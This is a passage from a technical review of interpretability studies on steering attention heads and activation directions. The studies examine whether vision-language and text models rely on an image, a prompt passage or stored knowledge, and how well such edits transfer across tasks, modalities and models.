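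Lietzow and colleagues kept only pictures for which the unedited model answered both questions correctly, which left 73 to 212 of 467 pictures per model. This ensures that each run starts with a correct answer that the intervention could make wrong. It also excludes every picture for which the model said "blue" when asked about strawberries in general, which is the failure someone would want to fix. The experiment therefore shows what these models need when they recall a colour correctly, but not that amplifying the same heads would correct their failures.

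The results from Ortu and colleagues don't fit the pattern, because steering towards memory worked better relative to the share of examples each edit could change. In LLaVA-NeXT, 73% of examples initially favoured the image, and the edit towards memory reduced this to 26%, a cut of almost two thirds. The edit towards the image reduced the share favouring memory from 27% to 16%, a cut of about two fifths. They chose the number of heads to maximize factual accuracy, which favours the memory direction, and their prompts don't name a source. Still, an edit that weakens the image heads while strengthening the memory heads may avoid the problem with adding a single vector.

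In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) also studied Visual CounterFact but had little success even when steering towards the image. They subtracted the average activation for normal pictures from the average for recoloured ones and added the resulting vector at every token. They built the vector from 200 colour examples and tested it on the other 293. Accuracy in reporting the picture's colour rose by 1.4 to 3.4 points in three models, and by at most 3.8 points in a variant with a sparse autoencoder.

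These gains look small partly because accuracy was already between 84% and 88%. In Qwen2-VL, the vector corrected about a third of the wrong answers (11 of about 34) and made one correct answer wrong. *Pixels Versus Priors* reports success on 93.6% of the wrong answers it tested in the same model. The difference could come from testing on new pictures or from the vector itself, which contrasts two pictures rather than two questions.

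Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also question the practice of editing only the last token. They copied activations from a run with an image of a yellow banana into a run with an image of a blue one. Replacing the last token's activation flipped 0–1% of answers to the usual colour, while replacing the activations of all tokens in the same layer flipped 60–84%. The image tokens accounted for most or all of this effect.

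Their conclusion that last-token edits fail in vision-language models is too broad, since all three methods described above work there. The results likely differ because their patch changes the picture but keeps the question the same. At the layers they patched, information about the banana's colour probably hadn't reached the last token yet, while information about which source the question asks for may already have been there.

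Models favour the image over stored knowledge on colour, but not on every attribute. *Seeing or Knowing?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that six models favoured the image on colour and size but stored knowledge on counts, weights, places and times. *CounterCount* (2026) tested 16 models on pictures with the wrong number of some part. Accuracy fell from 91.6% on normal pictures to 49.5%, and most errors gave the usual number. The claim that vision is the default therefore holds for colour and perhaps size, but steering towards the image may not be easier for other attributes.

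### Varying the picture instead of the question

Lietzow and colleagues selected their heads by comparing two questions about one picture. A head could pass this test by responding to the words "here" and "usually", whether or not the picture conflicts with stored knowledge. To check for this, they reran the selection with the question fixed, comparing a normal picture with a recoloured one. The table shows the effect of removing the promoting heads found this way.

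| Model | "Usually" answers flipped | "Here" answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 1.4% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.5% | 9.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 3.8% | 32.1% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 35.7% | 17.4% |
| PaliGemma 10B | 25.7% | 1.8% |

The paper concludes that answers from the image are more robust either way, because 1.8% to 40.6% of "here" answers flipped in this test, compared with 68% to 96% of "usually" answers in the main experiment. But the two ranges come from removing different sets of heads. Within this test, three of the five models show the opposite pattern, where removing the heads damages answers from the image and barely affects answers from memory.

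So answers from the image also depend on particular heads, at least in Qwen2.5-VL 3B and LLaVA-NeXT. But neither search found a small set of heads whose removal eliminates most answers from the image, whereas the first search found such a set for answers from memory. Image information may have more routes to the answer, including some that don't pass through the last token's heads.

The researchers report that 61% of the heads selected by comparing pictures were also selected by comparing questions. That figure includes both promoting and suppressing heads, so a shared head may promote in one comparison and suppress in the other. They acknowledge that a cleaner test would combine both questions with both pictures. A head that handles the conflict should have a larger effect when the "usually" question is paired with the recoloured picture than the separate effects of question and picture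 would predict.

### Finding the same heads again

Heads can generalize to a second dataset in two senses. In rediscovery, researchers repeat the search on the new data and find many of the same heads, which shows that the same parts of the model matter for both datasets. In reuse, they apply the edit to the new data with the original heads and settings, without another search. If this works, the edit itself carries over, which is what someone needs if they can't collect labelled conflicts for every new kind of question. Hua and colleagues tested reuse by finding heads on one set of pictures and scaling the same heads on four others.

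Lietzow and colleagues tested whether a new search would find the same promoting heads as the colour experiment, using 42 pictures from WHOOPS!, each turned into a pair of questions. One picture shows a snowplow clearing sand, where the answer from memory is "snow". These conflicts involve shapes, settings and uses of objects as well as colours, and the answers can be any word. The researchers kept the pictures for which a model gave different top answers to the two questions. The table shows how many of the colour experiment's promoting heads the new search found, and what happened when the researchers removed the promoting heads found on WHOOPS!.

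| Model | Pictures | Heads found again | "Usually" answers flipped | "Here" answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 26 | 8 of 9 | 57.7% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 33 | 19 of 21 | 48.5% | 6.1% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 21 | 20 of 24 | 38.1% | 14.3% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 17 | 7 of 8 | 58.8% | 11.8% |
| PaliGemma 10B | 27 | 12 of 12 | 59.3% | 3.7% |

(In this dataset, the questions about stored knowledge say "generally" instead of "usually".)

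The new search found 66 of the 74 heads again. This overlap is strong evidence that the heads aren't specific to colour words, because a head that only wrote colours could not help with snow and sand. The overlap is weaker evidence that the heads are specific to conflicts, because both datasets contrast a question about "here" with a question about what is usual, and heads that respond to that wording would turn up in both.

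The removal results do not test whether the models reuse the colour heads, because the researchers removed heads they had selected on WHOOPS! itself and measured the effect on the same 17 to 33 pictures. In Qwen2.5-VL 3B, for example, only 8 of the 13 promoting heads in the new set come from the colour experiment, so the other five may account for part of the effect. Removing only the original nine colour heads would have shown whether they are enough to produce it. In LLaVA-NeXT, the difference between the two kinds of question is not statistically significant.

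Ortu and colleagues moved in the opposite direction, from WHOOPS-AHA! to the recoloured pictures in Visual CounterFact. They used prompts such as "The color of the strawberry is", selected 20 new heads of each kind on these pictures, and applied the same attention edit. A positive λ again considerably raised the share of answers favouring memory. A negative λ had almost no effect, because the models already followed the picture nearly every time. This experiment too selected new heads instead of reusing the original ones, although the paper presents the heads as a transferable mechanism.

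Within each model, the lists of heads from the two datasets overlap. Of the 20 image heads, 13 are on both lists in LLaVA-NeXT and 14 in Gemma3. Two random lists of 20 would share fewer than one head on average, so this overlap is far above chance. For memory heads, the paper says that 10 of 20 are identical "across the two models". This probably means that the two datasets' lists share 10 memory heads within each model, since LLaVA-NeXT and Gemma3 have different numbers of layers and of heads per layer, and so can't sensibly have heads in common.

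On that reading, half of the memory heads and about a third of the image heads changed with the dataset. Some of those changes may be unimportant if heads near the cut-off merely swapped places. But the memory heads overlap least between datasets, and an edit towards stored knowledge has to strengthen them. Neither team reports how well its original heads and settings would have steered the model on the second dataset.

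## What carries over when the task changes

Shih and colleagues tested reuse, but with directions in text-only models rather than heads in vision-language ones. A direction they learned on questions about colours lost most of its effect when they applied it unchanged to questions about what objects are made of. Minder and colleagues had earlier found a direction that kept working on multi-hop questions and arithmetic, but they pushed every prompt to a hand-picked value, a more forceful edit than the one Shih and colleagues used.

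### Varying how authoritative a claim sounds

Shih and colleagues keep a false claim fixed and change only its framing, as in the purple grass example. They vary the wording ("definitely" or "an unverified rumor"), the credibility of the source, the evidence it cites, whether others agree, and how confident the speaker sounds. They count the model as following the passage if it gives the passage's colour the highest logit among twelve colours. Qwen2.5-7B followed the passage on 90% of prompts with the high-authority framing and 14% with the low-authority framing.

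The researchers compute their authority direction d at each layer from 200 high-authority and 200 low-authority prompts, all with true passages. The direction is the high-authority average minus the low-authority average. They then test d in two ways on prompts with false claims.

### Adding more authority than the wording does

The first test was vector addition. Adding 4d at layer 21 of Qwen2.5-7B raised the share of answers that followed the passage from 14% to 76% on low-authority prompts. Subtracting 3d cut that share from 90% to 6% on high-authority prompts. A random vector of the same length had a much smaller effect.

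These edits are poor evidence that the unedited model uses d, because they are several times larger than the natural difference. Adding d, the average gap between the two framings, once would imitate the change in wording at that layer, but the researchers added it four times. The steered high-authority prompts ended up at 6%, below the 14% of ordinary low-authority prompts, so the edit had a larger effect than the change in wording. In a separate run with 3d, the logit of the passage's colour rose by 6.0 on average and that of the stored colour fell by 8.2, which together multiply the odds of the passage's colour over the stored one by more than a million.

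In 76% of examples, the passage's colour had the largest logit increase among the twelve candidates, so the direction doesn't simply promote one fixed colour. The effect also carried over between different ways of expressing authority. In Qwen and Llama, directions from prompts about wording, credibility, evidence and agreement each worked on the other three types of prompt. The speaker's confidence was the exception. Changing "I might be wrong" to "I am certain" moved Qwen's answers by only about one percentage point, and the direction from that contrast had little effect on any of the prompts.

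### Exchanging naturally occurring values

In the second test, Shih and colleagues swap the coordinates along d between the high- and low-authority versions of each false claim, so every value comes from a real prompt. Swapping at one layer has little effect, so they repeat it at eight layers of Qwen (every second layer from 10 to 24), and the model recomputes everything after each edit.

They score the result by gap closure:

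gap closure = [(p_L←H − p_L) + (p_H − p_H←L)] / (p_H − p_L)

Here p_H and p_L are the shares of high- and low-authority prompts on which the unedited model follows the passage. The term p_L←H is the share for low-authority prompts given high-authority values, and p_H←L is the share for high-authority prompts given low-authority values.

Suppose the unedited shares are 0.90 and 0.14, and the exchange changes them to 0.64 and 0.40. The low-authority prompts have gained 0.26, and the high-authority prompts have lost 0.26:

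gap closure = (0.26 + 0.26) / 0.76 = 0.68

The difference between the two framings has shrunk from 0.76 to 0.24, which closes 68% of the gap. This score can exceed 1, the point at which the model follows the passage equally often under both kinds of prompt. In a complete exchange, the model would follow the passage at a rate of 0.90 under low-authority prompts and 0.14 under high-authority prompts, giving a score of (0.76 + 0.76) / 0.76 = 2. A gap closure of 0.68 is therefore about a third of a full swap in both directions.

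The table gives the results for three models on the colour questions. The last column is half the gap closure, which is how far the average prompt moved towards behaving like its opposite.

| Model | Gap closure | 95% interval | Share of a full swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68% | 61–75% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% | 48–64% | 28% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 30% | 25–37% | 15% |

The paper's abstract describes this as reproducing 30–68% of the shift that authority causes. The last column shows how far the exchange makes a rumour work like a firm statement.

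Even a third of a swap is meaningful, because the intervention changes only one coordinate per layer and uses values the model produces by itself. Exchanging values along purely random directions had almost no effect. Shih and colleagues also tested stricter controls, using directions that follow the natural variation in the activations but exclude the authority direction. In Qwen, the authority direction beat the best of these by a wide margin. The paper reports a factor of 18 for one type of control, although the individual scores in its appendix imply about 7. In Llama, the authority direction was only 1.2 times as effective as the best control of another type, and in OLMo the difference was marginal. The evidence that the unedited model relies on this particular direction is therefore good for Qwen but weak for Llama and OLMo.

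### Reusing a direction on other questions

For the transfer test, Shih and colleagues built a second task from 132 objects and the materials they are made of, with twelve possible answers, none of them a colour. Without a passage, Qwen gave the right material 99% of the time. Changing the authority of a false claim moved its answers by 56 percentage points, so the behaviour exists in both tasks. The researchers learned material directions from 48 of the objects and tested on the other 84.

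They then swapped values along each task's directions on both kinds of question. The values always came from the task being tested, so only the directions could come from the other task. The table shows gap closure in Qwen2.5-7B.

| Questions | Directions from the same task | Directions from the other task |
|---|---|---|
| Colours | 73.6% | 21.4% |
| Materials | 57.4% | 8.5% |

(The first figure differs from the 68% above because it belongs to a separate analysis.)

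Material directions kept about 29% of the native effect when applied to colours. This is clearly more than noise, since it beat the strongest control by 20 percentage points. Colour directions kept about 15% when applied to materials, but this beat the strongest control by only about 4 points, with an interval that extends down to zero, so it is uncertain whether they have any specific effect on materials.

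The comparison unfairly favours the native colour directions, because the researchers tested them on the same 36 things, such as grass, that they had used to learn them. This advantage seems to matter little, because in another experiment they learned colour directions from 36 things and tested them on 24 new ones, and gap closure was still about 65%. Colour directions therefore transfer well to new objects as long as the question is still about colour. The loss appears when the task changes, but Shih and colleagues point out that the two tasks also used different prompts for estimating the directions, so they can't attribute the loss to the task alone.

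### Reusing values instead of directions

A direction determines which part of the activation an edit changes, and a value determines what that part becomes. The researchers could therefore ask the opposite question, whether values from colour prompts work on material questions when the material task supplies the direction. If z_colour is the coordinate of a colour prompt along the colour direction, z_material is the current coordinate of the material prompt, and s_material is the material direction, the edit is

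h′ = h + (a·z_colour + b − z_material)·s_material

The constants a and b convert one task's scale to the other's. The researchers fit them at each layer using prompts without a conflict.

This closed 68.4% of the gap on materials. When the researchers scrambled which values counted as high or low authority, the same procedure closed only 7.7%. The conversion was unnecessary, because raw colour values closed 76.3%, which differs from 68.4% by less than the margin of error.

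At this score, the average probability of the passage's material fell from 60% to 35% on high-authority prompts and rose from 3% to 17% on low-authority prompts. Both changes are in the right direction, but a rumour with "high-authority" values still has far less effect than a firm statement.

Shih and colleagues present this as a second form of transfer, and the scrambled control supports that interpretation. But the colour prompts seem to contribute little beyond a suitably high or low number for each layer. Replacing the individual colour values with one average for high authority and one for low authority worked about as well (70.2%), as did using averages from the material task itself (76.6%). The researchers made all of these comparisons after seeing the main result and chose which to report from more than a hundred measurements, so the differences between 68% and 77% deserve little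 weight.

Value transfer also doesn't remove the need to study the new task. A developer who wants to control how much a model defers to claims about materials still needs prompts about materials to find the direction. Finding it in this case took 48 objects with four pairs of prompts each, and the prompts didn't have to contain false claims. That is a modest amount of work for a narrow task, but the developer has to repeat it for each new one, and a deployed assistant receives questions of every kind.

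### A direction that reads well and does nothing

The third pair of tasks concerns facts about states and countries. Here Shih and colleagues compare how well a direction from one task detects authority in the other with how much effect it can have there. They measure detection by the chance that a random high-authority prompt has a higher coordinate along that direction than a random low-authority one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

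| | States → countries | Countries → states |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited effect of authority | 0.454 | 0.492 |
| Detection with the imported direction | 0.995–1.000 | 1.000 |
| Largest effect of exchanging values | 0.014 | 0.038 |

Detection is essentially perfect, but the exchange has almost no effect. The largest effects come from trying all 28 layers and picking the best. With the layer chosen by cross-validation instead, the effects were 0.001 and −0.008.

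This contrast is weaker evidence against transfer than the material test. The researchers exchanged values at one layer at a time, although they had needed eight layers to get a large effect on colours. They also report no result for native directions in this setting. If exchanging a direction learned on countries at one layer also did not change answers to questions about countries, the failure would be due to the edit rather than the change of task.

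The behaviour that these directions are supposed to control depends heavily on the surrounding text, even within one task. In the unedited model, adding redundant statements to each prompt, such as ones that identify each entity with itself, cut the effect of authority from 0.454 to 0.120 on countries and from 0.492 to 0.065 on states. Irrelevant padding had a similar effect.

### The same notes under another heading

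A change of task can be much smaller than going from colours to materials. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied assistants that save notes from earlier conversations and add the relevant ones to the prompt when the user asks a question. The paper calls these notes memory, but they are text in the prompt, not knowledge in the weights. In one experiment on Qwen-3 8B, they presented the same facts either as saved notes, with the heading "MEMORY" and the memory system's instructions, or as a short block of context with neither.

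They had already found a group of features near layer 34 that the model uses when it answers from notes. For each framing, they computed a direction in the activations of those features:

d = ½(activation with a correct fact + activation with a false fact) − activation with no fact

The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74, where 1 means identical. Two directions from random halves of the notes prompts had a similarity of 0.94, so the framing did change the direction, but the two were still similar. Mao and colleagues then steered prompts containing a false fact with each direction. They measured the change in log P(false fact) − log P(stored answer), which is positive when steering makes the model rely more on the text in the prompt.

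| Direction from | Effect on notes prompts | Effect on plain-context prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Notes | −2.30 | +1.02 |
| Plain context | −0.02 | +0.32 |

The notes direction cut the odds of the false fact about tenfold when the fact appeared as a saved note, but almost tripled them when it appeared as plain context. Someone who tested this edit only on notes and then used it to make the model trust ordinary documents less would make it trust them more.

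Mao and colleagues call the +1.02 the wrong sign, but by their own definition, adding d should increase reliance on the prompt, so −2.30 is the surprising result. They describe that result as "dampening", which suggests they may have subtracted the direction instead. Even that wouldn't fully explain the results, because elsewhere in the paper, adding the notes direction to notes prompts in the same model at the same strength gives +0.10, and subtracting it gives −0.53. The reversal between the framings is a useful warning, but it needs replication before anyone relies on its size. The bottom row is also weak evidence about transfer, because the plain-context direction barely worked on its own prompts.

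The features carried over better than the direction did. Mao and colleagues repeated their search with a second notes system, which stores keywords and summaries instead of plain sentences. The most frequent feature from the first system was among the top five at every stage of the second. This is rediscovery in the same sense as for Lietzow and colleagues' heads, and it can occur even when a steering direction fails to transfer.

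### The same heads with different outputs

*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) shows how a component can matter in several settings while its output points in a different direction in each. The experiments involve no source conflicts. Llama and Qwen models get a few examples of a relation, such as hot → cold and big → small, and have to apply it to a new word. Each of seven relations appears in three formats: English word pairs, word pairs in another language (mainly French), and multiple-choice questions.

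They rank the attention heads in two ways. In the first, called patching, they disrupt the examples in a prompt so that the relation disappears, replace one head's output with its average output on intact prompts, and measure how much more likely the right answer becomes. The sum of the top heads' outputs is called a function vector. The second ranking doesn't use the answer. They compute how similar a head's outputs are for every pair of prompts, then check whether pairs with the same relation are more similar than other pairs, regardless of format. The sum of the top heads' outputs in this ranking is called a concept vector.

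In all four models, the two rankings had no heads in common in their top five, and between zero and four in their top twenty. For the same relation, function vectors from word pairs were nearly perpendicular to those from multiple-choice questions. The heads that drive the answer therefore produce a signal closer to "opposite, in a multiple-choice question" than to a general "opposite".

To test steering, Opiełka and colleagues wrote prompts with three examples of antonyms followed by two English–French translations. The unedited model usually continues with a translation. For the word "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave the beginning of the French translation a probability of 49% and the antonym "sweet" 2%. For each vector the researchers added, the table shows the token whose probability rose the most and by how many percentage points.

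| Vector comes from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English word pairs | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| French word pairs | "su" (the start of a French antonym), +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

Function vectors work best when the prompt keeps the original format. When the format changes, they still push the model towards the original one, even making it output an opening bracket as if to choose option (a). Concept vectors have a smaller effect when the format matches, but their effect is more consistent across formats.

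Concept vectors therefore look like the better choice for transfer, with some reservations. The researchers chose the concept heads for their consistency across these same three formats, which explains some of the consistency in the results. They also tuned the strength of the edit on antonyms, the relation in this example. Concept vectors did almost nothing when the prompt contained no examples of the relation, so they can strengthen a task already present in the prompt but can't introduce one.

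The heads varied less across formats than their outputs did. When the researchers patched from one format into another, the search still found many of the same function-vector heads and none of the concept-vector heads. From French to English word pairs, four of the top five heads were the same. But patches into multiple-choice prompts changed the probability by at most 0.02, compared with up to 0.41 for English word pairs, so the lists of heads for those prompts are weaker evidence.

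The authority directions may fail to transfer for a similar reason. A head that passes on information about authority could be active in both the colour and material tasks but write that information along a different direction in each. Detection could still be near-perfect, because a direction from one task needs to overlap only slightly with the other task's direction to separate prompts that differ mainly in authority. This explanation is untested, because Shih and colleagues worked with the whole residual stream and didn't trace their directions back to individual heads.

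### What a successful edit allows one to conclude

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, suggest another possibility, that a concept may occupy several dimensions rather than one. Two datasets can then yield different directions, each capturing only part of the same space, depending on which part varies most in each dataset. If so, the colour and material directions could both be correct and still transfer poorly.

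Shih and colleagues tested something close to this by exchanging up to four coordinates per layer instead of one. On new things in the colour task, gap closure rose from 65% with one coordinate to 138% with two and 167% with four, which is most of the effect of a full swap. However, when they shuffled the authority labels before computing the directions, the results were at least as good in all 99 attempts with two coordinates and in 66 of 99 with four. The two prompts in a pair differ only in their framing, so copying more of one activation into the other probably transfers some of the framing's effect, whichever directions the researchers use. The extra coordinates change the answer, but the experiment can't show that they represent authority. The researchers didn't test the extra coordinates on materials.

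Joshi and colleagues sort claims about a model's internals into three levels, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Here, association means reading authority from the activations, and intervention means changing the answer by editing them. The third level, counterfactual, is the claim that the model would have answered a particular prompt differently if its authority signal had been different. Evidence for one level doesn't establish the next. They argue that successful steering identifies a "control handle", and that calling it the model's own variable for a concept requires more evidence, including transfer to other kinds of data. By that standard, Shih and colleagues have found one handle for authority in questions about colour and another in questions about materials. They haven't found a general authority variable, but they don't claim to have ruled one out. The tasks might share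 a nonlinear representation that a linear direction can't capture, or differ in the scale and geometry of their activations.

Interpretability papers may often overstate how far their findings generalize. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 such papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. One recurring pattern was generalizing from a single distribution of prompts. Their count depends on treating verbs such as "encodes" as causal claims, though they concede that using these verbs may only be a habit of the field.

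They also propose borrowing from the theory of transportability, which specifies when a causal effect measured in one population should hold in another. Applying the theory requires knowing which parts of the system differ between the two settings. For a language model, that would mean knowing how it processes a colour question differently from a material question. Joshi and colleagues list as an open problem whether transportability criteria could predict, before an edit is made, which prompts the edit will work on.

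## What carries over to another modality or another model

An edit found on text might fail on pictures because the model uses different components for them. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) compares the components used for text and pictures on five tasks posed in both forms, such as counting the bananas in a list of words or in a picture. The prompts contain no source conflicts, so the results show how much the components overlap but not whether steering works in either form.

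For each version of a task, they look for the circuit, the smallest set of attention heads and individual MLP neurons that does most of the work. They test a candidate set as follows:

1. Run a different prompt from the same task, with a different answer, and save the activations.
2. Run the original prompt, but overwrite every component outside the set with its saved activation.
3. Measure how much of the right answer's lead over the other answer survives.

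faithfulness = (lead with the set − lead with every component overwritten) / (normal lead − lead with every component overwritten)

The circuit is the smallest set that scores above 80%. To compare two circuits, Nikankin and colleagues divide the number of components in both by the number in either. Large circuits overlap by chance, so they correct for this:

normalized overlap = (overlap − overlap of random circuits) / (1 − overlap of random circuits)

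An overlap of 0.25, for example, becomes 0.17 if random circuits of the same sizes overlap by 0.10.

Across three vision-language models, the normalized overlap between the text and picture circuits averaged 18%. Nikankin and colleagues then swapped parts of the circuits. For example, they kept the picture circuit's components at the question and the text circuit's components everywhere else. The table shows the overlap at each part of the prompt and the effect of swapping that part.

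| Part of the prompt | Overlap | Effect of the exchange on faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| The list or picture | about 0% | Falls to the level of random components |
| The question | 12% | Small |
| The last token | 38% | Small |

The model therefore reads lists and pictures with different components, but the components it uses afterwards are largely interchangeable. This is mildly encouraging for source control because most of the edits in earlier sections act at the last token. However, the 38% is an average over heads and MLP neurons, so it doesn't show how many heads the two forms share.

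The exchanges measure faithfulness rather than accuracy, which Nikankin and colleagues improved with a separate edit called back-patching. They noticed that image-token activations come to resemble those of matching text only in later layers, so they copied these late activations into earlier layers and ran the model again. This raised accuracy on pictures by an average of 4.6 points, closing about a third of the gap with text. They tried many pairs of layers and chose the best for each task and model, so the gain may be somewhat inflated.

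### Heads that two models share

Developers build many vision-language models by attaching an image encoder to a trained language model, called the backbone. Two models with the same backbone have the same number of layers and heads, so a researcher can find a head in one and edit the head at the same position in the other.

Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, looked for heads that locate objects in images. They asked a model to draw a box around whatever a phrase described, then ranked its heads by how much attention they gave to the correct region while the model wrote the box's coordinates. They named the 20 highest-ranked heads "visual retrieval heads". Setting these heads' outputs to zero in Qwen2.5-VL-7B cut accuracy from 86% to 7%, while zeroing 20 random heads had almost no effect. Accuracy also fell sharply in the other ten models they tested.

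They then zeroed the heads in one model that were at the same positions as those found in another model with the same backbone. The table shows accuracy in percent for two models built on Llama 3.

| Model | Unedited | Random heads removed | Own heads removed | Other model's heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magma-8B | 68.8 | 64.0 | 7.8 | 0.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B | 85.8 | 77.8 | 5.0 | 5.8 |

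Removing the transferred heads harms performance as much as removing the model's own. Magma may have scored exactly zero partly because it stopped writing valid boxes, although Qwen2.5-VL still wrote valid boxes, in the wrong places, when its own heads were removed.

Park and colleagues report similar results for two other pairs. In their published lists, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B share 15 of their top 20 heads, and Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B share 18. Random lists would share fewer than one on average. The models in each pair have different image encoders and instruction training, so the important heads seem to come mostly from the backbone they share.

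These experiments test whether a model needs the heads to find an object, which is different from choosing between an object and its caption. One possible link to source control is L19H26, the image promotion head that Hua and colleagues scaled in Qwen2.5-VL. If both papers number heads the same way, it is one of that model's visual retrieval heads, but their router head, L11H14, is not. L19H26 is missing from InternVL3-8B's list of visual retrieval heads, so the overlap may not extend to a second model.

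### Applying text vectors to pictures

In *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025) took vectors from text-only backbones and added them to the vision-language models built on those backbones. For spatial relations, the vector is the average activation on spatial words minus the average on other words in the same sentences. They computed the vectors from text alone, but used 500 to 600 labelled questions about pictures per task to choose the layer and strength.

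The table shows accuracy in percent on 150 new questions about spatial relations. "Prompt" is the best of 30 written instructions, without steering.

| Model | Unedited | Prompt | Vector on image tokens | Vector on text tokens | Vector on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma2-3B | 76.0 | 74.0 | 78.7 | 83.3 | 81.3 |
| PaliGemma2-10B | 79.3 | 77.3 | 78.7 | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| Idefics3-8B | 73.3 | 75.3 | 76.7 | 80.0 | 80.7 |

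Most of the gain comes from editing the text tokens, so the transfer is from the backbone to the vision-language model rather than from text to pictures. Editing only the image tokens gained four questions in the first model, lost one in the second and gained five in the third. On counting, editing only the image tokens had an even smaller effect, at most 2.7 points.

With the same layers and strengths, the vectors raised accuracy on five other datasets by an average of 7.6 points, compared with 1.0 for prompts. Much of the gain came from CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes, where Idefics3's counting accuracy rose from 60% to 94%. Without CLEVR, the average gain is about 4.6 points. These results are good evidence that the settings carry over between datasets, but weaker evidence about transfer to another modality, because Gan and colleagues again chose which tokens to edit for each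 dataset, using 25 or 50 labelled examples.

*Line of Sight* (2025) provides evidence against transfer from text to images. Vectors made from text embeddings were ineffective when added to a model's image tokens, while vectors made from pictures of two kinds of object could change what the model described. For example, a farm scene with hay bales became a picnic with pizza.

### Models that generate both text and images

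The clearest tests of transfer between modalities use models that generate text and images with the same weights. In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) studied three such models (UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid). For each concept, they made a vector from 100 pairs of sentences, such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad", and another from 100 pairs of edited pictures. They then added each vector to the tokens of the other modality without adapting it.

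A language model judged whether each output had moved towards the intended side. Zeng and colleagues summarize the transfer as

recovery = success of the vector from the other modality / success of the vector from the same modality

The table gives recovery averaged over the three models and three ranges of layers.

| Concept | Text vector on images | Image vector on text |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 0.95 | 0.95 |
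| Colour | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Depth | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Chaos | 1.06 | 0.70 |
| Cleanness | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Age | 1.45 | 0.60 |
| Size | 1.12 | 0.32 |
| Left or right | 0.08 | 0.01 |

Recovery above 1 mostly reflects a weak baseline. In Emu3.5 and Liquid, vectors made from images steered images poorly, so text vectors could easily match them. UniAR is the better test because its image vectors steer images well. In its middle layers, text vectors recovered 84% of the effect on images, and image vectors recovered 74% of the effect on text.

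The vectors transfer even though the model's representations of the two modalities are far apart. In UniAR's middle layers, the average representation of happy pictures is more than ten times closer to that of sad pictures than to that of happy sentences. But the direction from sad to happy is similar in both modalities, with a cosine similarity of 0.47. Concepts whose directions were more similar across modalities tended to transfer better, although the correlation across all three models was only 0.38.

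Gan and colleagues' vector contrasts spatial words with other words, so it may only make position more prominent. That could explain why it improved results on spatial relations while Zeng and colleagues' vector, which has to specify left rather than right, failed. Source control also has to favour one source over another, so making sources more prominent in general would not be enough.

The gap between modalities can also make an edit less selective, so a direction learned from text may need recalibrating for pictures. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) used directions learned from text to make three vision-language models refuse more unsafe picture requests, but in the layers where this worked best, the models could also refuse safe ones. Centering the activations, or subtracting an average from them, properly separated the safe requests from the unsafe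 ones.

### Conflicts involving sound and video

Models that accept audio also tend to follow text when the two conflict. *Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026) traced separate circuits for text and audio and found that removing the text circuit made models rely on the audio again. Back-patching, the edit that Nikankin and colleagues used on pictures, raised average accuracy on the audio from 0.35 to 0.46, close to the 0.50 that the paper treats as an even balance. The procedure carried over from pictures to audio, but the researchers applied it to audio activations, so the result isn't evidence that the same components control both modalities.

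*Are Audio-Language Models Listening?* (2026) looks for heads directly. It calculates the share of each head's attention that goes to the audio, keeps the heads for which this share best predicts a correct answer, and uses them to steer the model towards the audio. This method also requires searching for new heads in the new modality.

When sound conflicts with video, audio-visual models usually favour the video. *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (2026) reports that conflict reduces their understanding of the audio by up to 56%. In *Compositional Failure in Audio-Visual LLMs* (2026), researchers replaced the output of one head at a time in VideoLLaMA2-7B with its average. This increased false answers for 21 heads, all in layers 15 to 18, and reduced them for none. They counted a head if the error rate changed by at least one percentage point on 100 examples, which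 can be a single answer. Chance alone doesn't easily explain why all 21 changes were increases, but many of the individual heads may not matter.

Other methods change the model's predictions or its weights instead of steering its internal components. *CAD* (2026) adjusts how the model combines predictions made with and without each source. *Seeing What Should Be Heard* (2026) retrains the model, which then switched from following the image to following the sound on 67 of 260 conflict examples.

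None of these studies tests whether source control transfers. A test would require finding a head or direction on one kind of conflict, such as a picture that contradicts its caption, and applying it unchanged to another, such as a recording that contradicts its transcript. *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that this would work. Sound has to pass through its own encoder before it competes with text, whereas both sides of a text conflict enter the model the same way.

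### Translating a vector for another model

Models with different backbones can have vectors of different lengths, and even when the lengths match, the same position in a vector need not mean the same thing. Researchers get around this by fitting a map from one model's activations to the other's. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), they fit it on neutral text:

h_B ≈ M·h_A + b

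If two models' activations for the same text, h_A and h_B, are related by h_B ≈ M·h_A + b, where M is a matrix and b is a constant vector, then a steering edit in model A can be converted into one for model B. Adding a steering vector v, scaled by α, to h_A adds αMv to the right-hand side, so the matching edit in model B is to add αMv to h_B.

A probe needs a different translation. Suppose w·h_A measures some property in model A, and N and c give the map in the opposite direction, so that h_A ≈ N·h_B + c. Then

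w·h_A ≈ (Nᵀw)·h_B + constant

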